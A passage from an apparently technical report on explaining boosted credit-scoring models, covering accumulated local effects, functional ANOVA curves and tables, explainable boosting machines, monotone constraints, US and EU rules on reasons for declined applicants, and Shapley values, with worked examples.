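2. Score each applicant in an interval twice, with utilisation at the
   interval's upper end and at its lower end, and take the difference
3. Average the differences within each interval
4. Add up the averages, starting from the lowest interval
```

The accumulated local effects method might score an applicant with 82% credit utilization as if she were at 80% and then at 84%, but never at 10%. Because each applicant is compared with herself, her late payments and file age cancel out, which doesn't happen when the lender averages the scores of real applicants with high utilization.

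Apley tested the method on 200 records with two nearly equal variables, where the outcome was the first variable plus the square of the second. He fitted a tree with 100 leaves. At low values of the first variable, partial dependence was much too high because it averaged in predictions for combinations of a low first variable and a high second one, which did not occur in the data. The accumulated curves were close to the truth for both variables. He found the same difference with neural networks on 50 simulated datasets.

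The method also takes less computation. It scores each applicant twice, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points scores each one 50 times. For a pair of variables, partial dependence needs 625 times as many scores.

For the three models in the table, the accumulated local effects of utilisation rise by 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45, if the applicants near the threshold are evenly spread on both sides of it. The third figure is better than 0.27, since the effects of utilisation and balance now add up to the full 0.9. But the first model's result still differs from the other two, and no summary of the model can show which of two identical variables really matters. The lender can avoid the question by dropping the balance before fitting, or by varying the balance and recalculating utilisation for each applicant.

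Single-variable curves are harder to interpret when interactions are strong. If the model multiplies two positively correlated variables that each average zero, each variable's partial dependence curve is flat, while its accumulated local effects curve is U-shaped. Apley thinks the choice between the two methods is largely academic, because nobody should interpret either curve without also looking at the joint effect of the two variables.

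Importance scores have the same trouble with correlation. A common alternative to Friedman's measure is to shuffle one variable's values among the records and measure how much accuracy falls, but this again creates impossible records. Shuffling only among similar records avoids this but understates the importance of correlated variables. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) report that when two inputs to a linear model have a correlation of 0.9, each keeps only 19% of its importance. A variable with little real influence could then rank above both.

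Zhu and Apley instead measure how much a variable's accumulated effects vary. They calculate this once for the average curve and once for a set of separate curves that preserve interactions, and a gap between the two results indicates an interaction. Boosted trees caused some difficulty because their jagged predictions can look like interactions, but a second version of their method that links similar records reduces the problem. The method's rankings resemble those from shuffling and Shapley values when correlations are mild, but Zhu and Apley found its rankings more reliable when correlations are strong.

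### A single tree, a rule ensemble and a boosted model

| | Can a person follow one decision by hand? | Is the summary complete? | Does it survive refitting on new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small single tree | Yes, in two or three tests | Yes, the tree is the model | Often not |
| Rule ensemble | Yes with ten rules, hardly with 300 | Only if it lists every term | Individual rules often change, their total less so |
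| Boosted model | No | Only if the trees have two leaves | Mostly |

The stability shown in the last column justifies accepting the drawbacks in the others. Correcting three records replaced the first split of the invented tree and reversed a lending decision. But in the boosted model of two-leaf trees, the same corrections lower the effect of high utilisation on the log-odds only from 1.40 to 1.26 and raise the effect of a late payment from 1.42 to 1.44. Friedman's importance scores were similarly stable, with a standard deviation of at most 4.3 points on a 100-point scale over his ten random samples, although the variables in those samples were uncorrelated.

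A rule ensemble falls in between. Refitting may shift weight between near-duplicate rules, such as the two Boston rules about house size, but partial dependence adds their effects together, so it changes less than the list of rules does. A bank that reports its ten most important rules to a supervisor every year may have to explain changes that barely affect anyone's score.

Friedman argued for boosting because he distrusted readings of unstable trees. Using boosting means accepting a partial account of a steadier model instead of an exact account of one that could easily have come out differently. He conceded that his plots were "not providing a complete description" and claimed only that they give some insight. Even for a ten-variable function he had generated himself, he thought a series of plots was unlikely ever to uncover the full formula.

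A lender can at least measure what the plots leave out. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues suggest reducing the model to its one- and two-variable effects and reporting the average difference from the original. Zhu and Apley propose reporting the share of the variation in the model's scores that those effects reproduce. With 20 variables, the reduced model has 20 curves and 190 surfaces, most of them nearly flat. A share of 98% would be reassuring about the portfolio as a whole, but the missing 2% could be concentrated in a few applicants whose scores the plots badly misrepresent.

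## Shallow trees and monotone constraints

If no tree in a boosted model makes more than two successive tests, a lender can show the whole model with a curve for each variable and a table for each pair of variables, whereas the plots in the previous section left part of the model out. Adding up an applicant's values from these curves and tables gives the model's exact log-odds for that applicant. A monotone constraint guarantees the direction of a variable's effect, for example that another late payment never lowers the estimated risk. Both restrictions limit what the model can learn, and researchers have measured the resulting loss of accuracy on several sets of loan data.

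### From leaves to curves and tables

A tree of depth two can use up to three variables, but each leaf depends on at most two. For example, the tree might test utilisation first, then late payments for heavy users of credit and file age for everyone else. No leaf combines late payments with file age, so the tree is the sum of two tables, one for utilisation and late payments and the other for utilisation and file age.

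Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, use this fact to convert a finished boosted model:

```
1. For every leaf, find the variables on its path and add the leaf's value
   (times the learning rate) to the curve or table for those variables
2. Move anything in a table that depends on only one of its two variables
   into that variable's curve
3. Shift each curve so that it averages zero over the applicants, and add
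   the shift to the constant
```

The result is the functional ANOVA form, named after the analysis of variance:

```
log-odds = constant + sum of one-variable curves + sum of two-variable tables
```

The curves are the main effects and the tables are the interactions. The conversion only rearranges the leaves, so every applicant keeps exactly the same score. A depth-one model has only curves. A depth-two model with p variables has at most p(p + 1)/2 curves and tables in total, or 55 for ten variables.

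Without step 2, the same model could be plotted in many different ways. For example, half of the effect of late payments could appear in the late-payment curve and half in the table it shares with utilisation, without changing any prediction. Trees mix effects in this way because they often test late payments below utilisation simply because late payments matter. Requiring every row and column of a table to average zero fixes how the effect is divided.

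### A model with two yes/no inputs

Let A be 1 for an applicant with high utilisation and B be 1 for an applicant with a late payment. A holds for 30% of applicants and B for 20%, independently. After step 1, the leaves of a small boosted model add up to

```
log-odds = −3 + 1.0·A + 1.5·B + 0.8·A·B
```

The table for A and B has 0.8 in the cell for people with both high utilisation and a late payment, and 0 in the other three. Of the people with high utilisation, 20% have a late payment, so the high-utilisation row averages 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Step 2 subtracts 0.16 from both cells in that row and adds it to the effect of high utilisation, which becomes 1.16.

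The same row now holds −0.16 and 0.64. The column for people with a late payment averages 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192, and the other column averages 0.3 × (−0.16) = −0.048. Moving these averages into the late-payment curve raises the effect of a late payment by 0.24, to 1.74. Step 3 makes the constant equal to the average log-odds:

```
log-odds = −2.352 + 1.16·(A − 0.3) + 1.74·(B − 0.2) + 0.8·(A − 0.3)·(B − 0.2)
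```

For an applicant with A = B = 1, the original form gives −3 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3. The centred form gives −2.352 + 0.812 + 1.392 + 0.448, which is also 0.3. The two forms agree for everyone else too:

| Applicant | Share | Utilisation curve | Late-payment curve | Interaction | Log-odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 56% | −0.348 | −0.348 | 0.048 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
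| High utilisation only | 24% | 0.812 | −0.348 | −0.112 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Late payment only | 14% | −0.348 | 1.392 | −0.192 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Both | 6% | 0.812 | 1.392 | 0.448 | 0.3 | 57.4% |

For someone with no late payment, high utilisation raises the log-odds by 1.0. The utilisation curve adds 1.16, while the interaction term falls from 0.048 to −0.112. Someone who read only the interaction column could wrongly conclude that heavy borrowing made her safer, so a reader has to add the curves to the interaction before drawing any conclusion from a table.

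The interaction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in log-odds across applicants, but leaving it out would lower the estimate for applicants with both problems from 57% to 46%. The lender can use the full form to calculate what any omitted table would have added for each applicant and report the worst case.

The charts also depend on who the applicants are. In the invented file of 1,000 applicants, high utilisation and late payments are as common as here, but 10% of people have both instead of 6%. Yang and colleagues handle such overlaps by weighting the averages in step 2 by the number of people in each cell and correcting rows and columns in turn until they stop changing. With the invented file's shares, the same model has main effects of 1.20 and 1.85, and the interaction for people with both problems falls from 0.448 to 0.30. A lender that redraws its charts every year on its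 latest applicants may therefore see them change even when the model has not.

### Explainable boosting machines

A lender can also fit the curves and tables directly. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed a model that adds together one-variable curves and a few selected tables. They reasoned that people can read a table as a heatmap, a grid coloured by value. The software package *InterpretML* (2019) includes a fast version of their method, called the explainable boosting machine (EBM).

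An EBM first learns a curve for each variable. It fits a small tree that can test only the first variable, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, updates the residuals and moves on to the second variable. It cycles through all the variables many times. It then chooses some pairs of variables and boosts them on the remaining residuals, using trees that can test only the two variables in the pair. Finally, it sums the trees for each variable into a curve and the trees for each pair into a table. To score an applicant, it looks up one number in each curve and table and adds them.

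Lou and colleagues called their procedure for choosing the pairs FAST. For each pair, it places one cut on each variable to divide the applicants into four groups, and uses each group's average residual as the prediction. It tries every combination of cuts and records the largest reduction in squared error. Running totals of the residuals let it evaluate each combination without going back to the records. In the invented file, the two curves for utilisation and late payments already predict default rates within about 1.5 points in all four groups. FAST would reduce the squared error by only about 0.05, compared with 5.8 for the first split on utilisation, so it would rank this pair low.

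Boosting the variables in turn changes their curves when they overlap. Ordinary boosting uses whichever variable gives the better split for each tree, so either utilisation or the card balance may end up with most of their shared effect. An EBM that takes strict turns tends to divide that effect between them. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the order of the variables doesn't matter when the learning rate is very low. But because each curve shows only part of the shared effect, a reviewer who looks only at utilisation will underestimate how much heavy borrowing raises the score.

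According to the documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the version that predicts amounts, the default since February 2024 has mixed in rounds that pick the most useful variable, as ordinary boosting does, and has smoothed the curves, which can change the graphs. A bank that refits the same data with newer software may therefore get different curves.

By default, this version also fits 16 models on different samples and averages them. The spread between the 16 gives error bounds around each curve. If a dip in a curve is smaller than the bounds, a reviewer has little reason to look for an explanation in borrowers' behaviour.

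### Ordinary boosting at depth two

An EBM and a depth-two XGBoost model have the same form, so Yang and colleagues asked whether a lender needs the EBM's special fitting procedure. They compared XGBoost at five depths with an EBM, with a model made only of smooth curves, and with GAMI-Net, a neural network that is also a sum of curves and tables. They fitted each model on ten random splits of the data. The Taiwan data here include only the 18 variables on bills and payments. The simulated data have seven variables, and their outcome is whether the lender approved the application, not whether the borrower defaulted.

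| Model | AUC, Taiwan data | Curves and tables | AUC, simulated approvals | Curves and tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, depth 1 | 0.772 | 18 and 0 | 0.745 | 7 and 0 |
| XGBoost, depth 2 | 0.774 | 18 and 93 | 0.754 | 7 and 18 |
| XGBoost, depth 3 | 0.776 | also three-way effects | 0.754 | also three-way effects |
| XGBoost, depth 5 | 0.775 | not counted | 0.753 | not counted |
| Smooth curves | 0.773 | 18 and 0 | 0.740 | 7 and 0 |
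| EBM | 0.774 | 18 and 49 | 0.753 | 7 and 11 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.770 | 12 and 1 | 0.753 | 4 and 2 |

Increasing tree depth beyond two raised AUC by at most 0.002 on either dataset, much less than the variation between the ten divisions. Adding the tables raised XGBoost's AUC by 0.009 on the simulated data but by only 0.002 on the Taiwan data, where 18 curves did about as well as 18 curves and 93 tables.

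Yang and colleagues then removed effects from the depth-two models. They treated each curve and table as one variable in a new regression, used the lasso and a stepwise search to choose which to keep, and refitted the weights without a penalty. This resembles RuleFit, except that it selects whole effects instead of single rules. On artificial data whose true function had five main effects and one interaction, the procedure reduced 10 curves and 45 tables to exactly those six effects, and the error on new data fell from about 0.51 to 0.43.

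On the Taiwan data, they first added monotone constraints to every variable and limited each to 20 bins, which lowered the AUC from 0.774 to 0.772. Pruning then reduced the model from 18 curves and 97 tables to 15 curves and 24 tables, and the AUC stayed at 0.772. The depth-one model has the same AUC with no tables, so a lender with these data would have little reason to keep the 24.

Loan data may have fewer strong interactions than some other data. When Yang and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals, increasing the tree depth from one to two cut the error from 0.66 to 0.41, presumably because the busy hours differ between working days and weekends.

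### Correlated variables and mortgage loans

Fitting all the curves before any table is a problem when variables are correlated. Suppose risk depends on the product of two variables that usually rise together. The product then resembles the square of either one, so the curves capture part of the interaction in the first stage, and an EBM does not correct them later.

*Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAMI-Tree, an alternative designed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It alternates between fitting curves and fitting tables until neither improves. Its leaves contain sloping lines instead of constants, so it needs fewer splits to follow a gradual rise in risk. After fitting, it also applies step 2 of the conversion.

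Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, tested the methods on simulated data with 45 interactions and 50,000 records. The noise alone gave a mean squared error of 0.25. With uncorrelated variables, GAMI-Tree had an error of 0.31 and the EBM 0.32. With correlations of 0.5, GAMI-Tree's error was 0.32, but the EBM's rose to 0.89, above XGBoost's 0.66.

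The differences were much smaller on real loans. Hu and colleagues predicted serious trouble, such as bankruptcy or payments 180 days late, for a million mortgage records with over 50 variables. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.861, GAMI-Tree 0.856, the EBM 0.853 and GAMI-Net 0.850. But GAMI-Tree and the EBM chose different tables. GAMI-Tree ranked the interaction between the unemployment rate and the borrower's credit score among its top four, while FAST missed it. The EBM instead used several tables involving a late-delinquency indicator that is true for only 0.2% of the records. A supervisor comparing these two models would therefore see different accounts of which variables act together.

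### How a monotone constraint works

XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* defines an increasing constraint on a variable as a requirement that the prediction never falls when that variable rises and the others stay the same. A sum of trees meets this requirement if every tree does, so XGBoost enforces it while growing each tree.

Suppose a lender wants predicted risk never to fall as utilisation rises. When the algorithm evaluates a split on utilisation, it rejects any cut point that would give the low-utilisation side a higher value than the high-utilisation side. Later splits could still break this order, so the algorithm also passes limits on these values down the tree.

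Suppose that, in the first tree for the invented file, the split at 70% utilisation gives −0.4 to the lower side and 0.6 to the upper side. The tree then splits both sides on late payments. Without any limits, the values would be:

| | No late payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation 70% or less | −0.55 | 0.50 |
| Utilisation above 70% | 0.30 | 1.20 |

This tree already meets the constraint, because the value rises with utilisation in both columns. But a common way to enforce it takes the midpoint of the two sides' values, here 0.1, and doesn't let leaves on either side of the split cross it. This lowers the value for people with a late payment and low utilisation from 0.50 to 0.1. It stops their value from exceeding that of heavy users who have never paid late, which the constraint doesn't require.

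Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, found this flaw in LightGBM and proposed two remedies. The first compares leaves with the values on the other side of the split instead of the midpoint. In this example, it would allow the 0.50 but then raise the 0.30 to 0.50. The second keeps separate limits for different parts of a leaf, so it would allow all four values, but it can take up to twice as long. They also suggested discouraging splits on constrained variables near the top of a tree, where the limits affect the most leaves.

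On census data about who earned more than $50,000, the best combination tested reduced the loss by as much as 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% at the model's best point. The gain probably shrinks because later trees can make up for the limits on earlier ones. In the example, a later tree can raise the estimate again for people with a late payment and low utilisation.

XGBoost's documentation warns that when there are few bins, monotone constraints may rule out every available cut point and leave trees unnecessarily shallow, and it recommends more bins. Yang and colleagues instead limited each variable to 20 bins to get smoother curves. A lender that wants both monotone constraints and smoother curves has to check on held-out data that the trees still find useful splits.

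### What the guarantee covers

Lenders want monotone constraints partly because noisy data can produce patterns that are hard to justify. If few people in the data have four late payments, and by chance most of them repaid, an unconstrained model may rate an applicant with four late payments as less risky than an otherwise identical applicant with three. Similarly, a declined applicant could learn that paying down her cards would have raised her predicted risk. Monotone constraints on these variables rule out such cases for every applicant, even when the model is too large to draw.

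The guarantee applies to the total log-odds, not to each chart. The two-input model above never lowers the log-odds when A or B changes from 0 to 1, but its interaction column falls when A changes from 0 to 1. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, warn that even the main-effect curve can dip in a monotone model if the inputs are correlated. A dip in one chart therefore doesn't show that the constraint has failed. To check, a reviewer has to add up the curve and all the tables for that variable.

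Their own method guarantees monotonicity and produces effects that can be drawn as charts. It chooses the important pairs of variables, fits a monotone XGBoost model that can combine only those pairs, and converts the result into curves and tables. On simulated data, it was as accurate as an unconstrained EBM. They also found a mistake in XGBoost's documentation. It implied that if a user allows utilisation to combine with late payments, and late payments to combine with income, one path could test all three variables. The code keeps every path within a single permitted set, so a path can test only two of them.

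The guarantee also holds only if the other inputs stay the same. When an applicant borrows more on the same credit limit, both her utilisation and her balance rise. If the lender has constrained utilisation but not the balance, the model can still assign her a lower risk because her balance is higher. A lender that wants the guarantee to hold for real changes in behaviour has to constrain every variable that moves with utilisation in a consistent direction.

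InterpretML can now apply monotone constraints while fitting an EBM, but its documentation recommends correcting the curves afterwards, because the algorithm may use a correlated variable to make up for the constrained one, which can hide the violation. Yang and colleagues object that corrections after fitting can bias the model and reduce its accuracy. InterpretML's correction changes only the curve, so if a variable must be monotone overall, the documentation says to leave out every table that contains it.

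### When a constraint hides a real pattern

XGBoost's documentation gives an example with simulated data in which the outcome rises with one variable but also oscillates around the trend. Adding a monotone constraint keeps the trend but removes the oscillations that the unconstrained model reproduces, even though they are really in the data.

Credit data contain real reversals too. On Poretschkin's scorecard, people with no mortgage or other property loan were riskier than people with one or two. If an analyst assumed that more loans mean more risk and constrained the variable accordingly, the model would have to treat people with none as at least as safe as the others. Koklev recommends leaving variables with an uncertain direction, such as age, unconstrained, and comparing curves before and after adding a constraint.

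A dip can also exist in the lender's data but not hold for new applicants. Suppose the lender accepted very heavy users of credit only when a loan officer saw something reassuring and didn't record it. The heaviest users in the data may then have repaid better than moderate ones, although an ordinary applicant with the same utilisation would be riskier. A constraint stops the model from applying this pattern to everyone, but it would appear to reduce accuracy in most tests, because the test data also come from accepted loans.

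### What constraints cost in accuracy

In a December 2025 benchmark, Koklev measured how much AUC falls under monotone constraints, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on five public datasets. The constrained and unconstrained models used the same variables, the same split into training and test records, and the same grid of settings to search. Koklev chose the direction of each constraint from economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data. The fall is given as a percentage of the unconstrained AUC, with an uncertainty range from 1,000 random resamples of the test records.

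The Polish data concern company bankruptcies. Lending Club was an online lending platform, and its models trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and faced a test on loans from 2017 and 2018. The last column gives the increase in the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities:

| Dataset | Records | Constrained variables | Average fall in AUC | Range across libraries | Increase in Brier score |
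|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish companies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.7% |
| German | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | −0.5 to 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0 to 0.1% | 0.0% |

On the two largest datasets, constraints barely reduced AUC. The percentage falls slightly understate the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If the unconstrained AUC on the Taiwan data is about 0.776, a fall of 1.1% is 0.009, or 3% of the model's advantage over guessing.

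The loss was largest for the Polish companies, where the Brier score also worsened by 13%. Koklev suggests that constraining many variables in a moderately sized file removes too much flexibility. That is plausible, but five datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the number of constraints. The largest files also have the fewest variables, and the loss was small on the tiny German file with four constraints.

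Koklev's other test suggests a different explanation. Reversing every constraint, so that predicted risk had to rise with income, for example, lowered XGBoost's AUC by an average of 8.6%, compared with 0.9% for the correct directions. On Give Me Some Credit, the loss was 21.2% instead of 0.2%. But on the Polish data, the loss was only 1.6 times as large with the reversed directions as with the supposedly correct ones. Perhaps many of the 41 financial ratios have no consistent direction, in which case the remedy would be fewer constraints rather than more data.

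Monotone constraints can change individual estimates even when the average loss in performance is small. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) used Lending Club loans to compare XGBoost with and without constraints. The constraints pulled the estimated default probabilities towards the average and lowered them more for people who defaulted than for people who repaid. The researchers conclude that constraints should not, in principle, harm access to credit, and that the model still relies on a similar range of variables. But a lender that kept the same cutoff would approve more future defaulters, so it should recalibrate the model and reset the cutoff after adding constraints.

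### How many charts can a person check?

Lou and colleagues considered a model made of curves and heatmaps readable because each part is readable. *BAM* (2026) presents another model of this type but holds that tables with complicated shapes make the whole model hard to interpret intuitively. It therefore restricts the effect of each pair of features to an ellipse, which a reader can describe with a few numbers.

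The pruned Taiwan model has 15 curves with at most 20 values each, or 300 in all, which a reviewer could read in an afternoon. It also has 24 tables with up to 400 cells each, or 9,600 in all. In a table of 400 cells, the 24,000 training accounts would average 60 per cell, about 13 of them defaulters. Estimated from those accounts alone, a cell's log-odds would have a standard error of about 0.3. The model reduces this error by also using data from neighbouring cells, but a reviewer can't reliably check a cell against its own default rate, as she could with a row of a scorecard.

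Tables also make it slower to find out how the model treats one variable. With 24 tables among 18 variables, each variable appears in nearly three tables on average, and the reviewer has to combine them all with the variable's curve. Before pruning, each variable appeared in about eleven tables, and hardly anyone could have told from the charts how a late payment affects different kinds of applicant, even though the charts contained the complete answer.

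The accuracy figures suggest that a lender can often use far fewer charts. On the Taiwan data, GAMI-Net's AUC with 13 charts was 0.004 lower than the depth-two model's with 111. On the simulated approvals, its AUC with six charts was 0.001 lower. It makes sense to start with curves alone, add one table at a time, and keep a table only if it improves the results on held-out loans and a credit officer can explain why the two variables should act together. A table of unemployment against credit score would probably pass. Many of the 93 tables in the unpruned Taiwan model pair one month's bill or payment with another's, and those seem hard to explain.

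## Giving a declined applicant reasons

The charts in the previous section describe a whole model and are mostly useful to the lender and its supervisor. A declined applicant wants to know what in her own record counted against her. With a scorecard, the lender can subtract her points for each variable from a reference value, but with a boosted model it has to divide the gap between her score and other people's scores among variables whose effects depend on one another. Shapley values are commonly used for this, but the resulting reasons depend on which applicants the lender compares her with.

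### What US law requires

The US rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under section 1002.9, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes it, a lender that declines an applicant must either state specific reasons in the notice or tell her that she has a right to them within 30 days if she asks within 60 days. The lender also can't just write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal followed its internal policies.

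The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to credit. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt her application, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

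If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors behind that score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Those factors don't replace the reasons for the lender's own decision.

For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The lender may also use any method that gives substantially similar results to either. The wording suits a scorecard, where each factor has its own points, but gives no guidance on a model in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

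### The rules in late 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 but did not change its rules on adverse action notices (section 1002.9). The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, changes the provisions on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special credit programmes and self-testing. Its most contested change removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer law group that opposes the rule, also lists adverse action notices as unchanged.

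The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs had sued in Washington in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which two other organisations filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. Both cases concern discrimination, discouragement and special credit programmes, so the duty to give reasons should remain whichever side wins.

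In *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also replaced its 2011 guidance on managing model risk. At the same time it withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The exclusion doesn't apply to boosted credit models, which are neither generative nor agentic.

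The OCC has since published a supervisory framework for AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the framework ignores the risk of refusals without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Regulation B requires reasons regardless of the guidance, but the guidance can affect how closely an examiner checks that the reasons are accurate.

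### An explanation in Europe

In the EU, the right to an explanation of an automated credit decision comes mainly from data protection law. The Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

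The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Its duties for such systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The court's ruling rests on data protection law, so it doesn't depend on that timetable.

The court's suggestion and the US notice can lead to different explanations. A US lender names the factors that counted most against the applicant, while a European one might say which change would have led to approval. The applicant may be unable to change the factor with the largest effect, or changing it alone might not have been enough for approval.

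### Reasons from a scorecard

Take the applicant from the first section who uses 82% of her credit limit, and give her one payment 30 days late. Her score on Poretschkin's card is then 19. Suppose the lender declines anyone above 10. The averages below are invented, and higher points still mean more risk:

| Variable | Her points | Average, applicants just inside the cutoff | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
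|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 15 | 10 | 5 | −9 | 24 |
| Payments 30 days late | 14 | 4 | 10 | −5 | 19 |
| Payments 60 days late | −3 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Payments 90 days late | −6 | −5 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Income | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mortgages | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 19 | 8 | 11 | −23 | 42 |

Her main problem is the late payment if the lender compares her with people who only just passed, but her utilisation if it compares her with everyone. Most people use far less of their credit than she does, while those who only just pass tend to be heavy users too. Both comparisons are on the CFPB's list, so the scorecard alone doesn't determine which to use. Once the lender has chosen, the reasons follow by arithmetic, which she could check herself if she had the scorecard and the averages.

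### Reasons from a rule ensemble

Rules add up like points, but one rule may contain several variables. The four-term model from the section on rule ensembles gave an applicant with 85% utilisation, a late payment, an 18-month-old file and two inquiries log-odds of −0.5. Another applicant, who passed, had 50% utilisation, no late payment, an old file and no inquiries, which gave log-odds of −2.2. The rule about high utilisation and a late payment accounts for 0.9 of the 1.7 difference, the young file for 0.5 and the inquiries for 0.3.

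If the lender treats the rule as one reason, "high utilisation together with a late payment" comes first by a wide margin. If it splits the 0.9 equally between the two variables, each gets 0.45 and the age of the file comes first. The official interpretations don't address combined reasons. Naming the two variables together would reflect the model's scoring more faithfully than ranking file age above each of them.

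Comparing two applicants rule by rule works while the list of rules is short. In an ensemble with 300 terms, dozens of rules may apply to one applicant and not the other, and many of them will be near-duplicates. The lender then has to add up their effects by variable, so it needs a principle for dividing the effect of a rule that uses several variables among those variables.

### Shapley values

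Lloyd Shapley, an economist and mathematician, devised the principle for dividing the winnings of a group of players. In credit scoring, the players are the variables and the winnings are the gap between two scores. Start with the record of a reference applicant, change one variable at a time to the declined applicant's value, and give each variable the resulting change in log-odds. When variables interact, the changes depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a variable is its average change over all possible orders:

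```
Shapley value of j = sum, over every set S of the other variables, of
    |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]
```

The number of variables is n, and |S| is the number in the set S. The value v(S) is the model's log-odds when the variables in S have the declined applicant's values and the others have the reference applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before j. The Shapley values add up to the whole gap in log-odds between the two applicants, and a variable that the model doesn't use gets zero.

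The two-input model from the previous section has log-odds of −3 + 1.0·A + 1.5·B + 0.8·A·B, where A marks high utilisation and B a late payment. With a cutoff of −1, the model declines an applicant with both flags, whose log-odds are 0.3, and approves everyone else. Against a reference applicant with neither flag, changing utilisation first adds 1.0 and the late payment then adds 2.3. In the other order, the late payment adds 1.5 and utilisation 1.8. The averages are 1.4 for utilisation and 1.9 for the late payment. Other reference applicants give other answers:

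| Reference applicant | Log-odds | Gap | Utilisation | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flag | −3.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| High utilisation only | −2.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Late payment only | −1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |

The main reason for declining her depends on which of the CFPB's two comparisons is used. When she is compared with all applicants, including the 6% who also have both flags, the late payment contributes 1.62 on average and utilisation 1.04. The applicants closest to the cutoff passed with only a late payment. She shares that problem with them, so utilisation accounts for the whole difference.

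The figures for all applicants also follow from the charts in the previous section. Because the two flags are independent, each Shapley value equals the variable's curve plus half the interaction. For utilisation, this is 0.812 + 0.224. A lender with a depth-two model can work out these values with hardly any extra computation.

### TreeSHAP, one leaf at a time

With 20 variables, there are more than a million sets S. Lundberg and Lee's TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, computes Shapley values without going through every set. The Shapley values of a boosted model are the sums of those for its individual trees, so TreeSHAP handles each tree separately.

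Their original version finds v(S) without reference applicants. It sends the applicant down the tree with the weighted pass that Friedman used for partial dependence, treating only the variables in S as known.

In the first four-leaf tree, the applicant has 82% utilisation, no late payment and an eight-year-old file. With nothing known, the pass gives the average default rate, 10%. With only her utilisation known, it gives 21.7%, and with her clean payment record known as well, 12.5%. The fast version gets the same Shapley values by going through the leaves:

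```
For every leaf:
1. List the variables tested on the path to it
2. For each of them, note two numbers:
     own   = 1 if the applicant's value leads towards the leaf, 0 if not
     share = the share of training records that went towards the leaf
             at that test
   (if the path tests a variable twice, multiply)
3. Add to the Shapley value of each variable j on the path:
     leaf value × (own_j − share_j) × weight
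```

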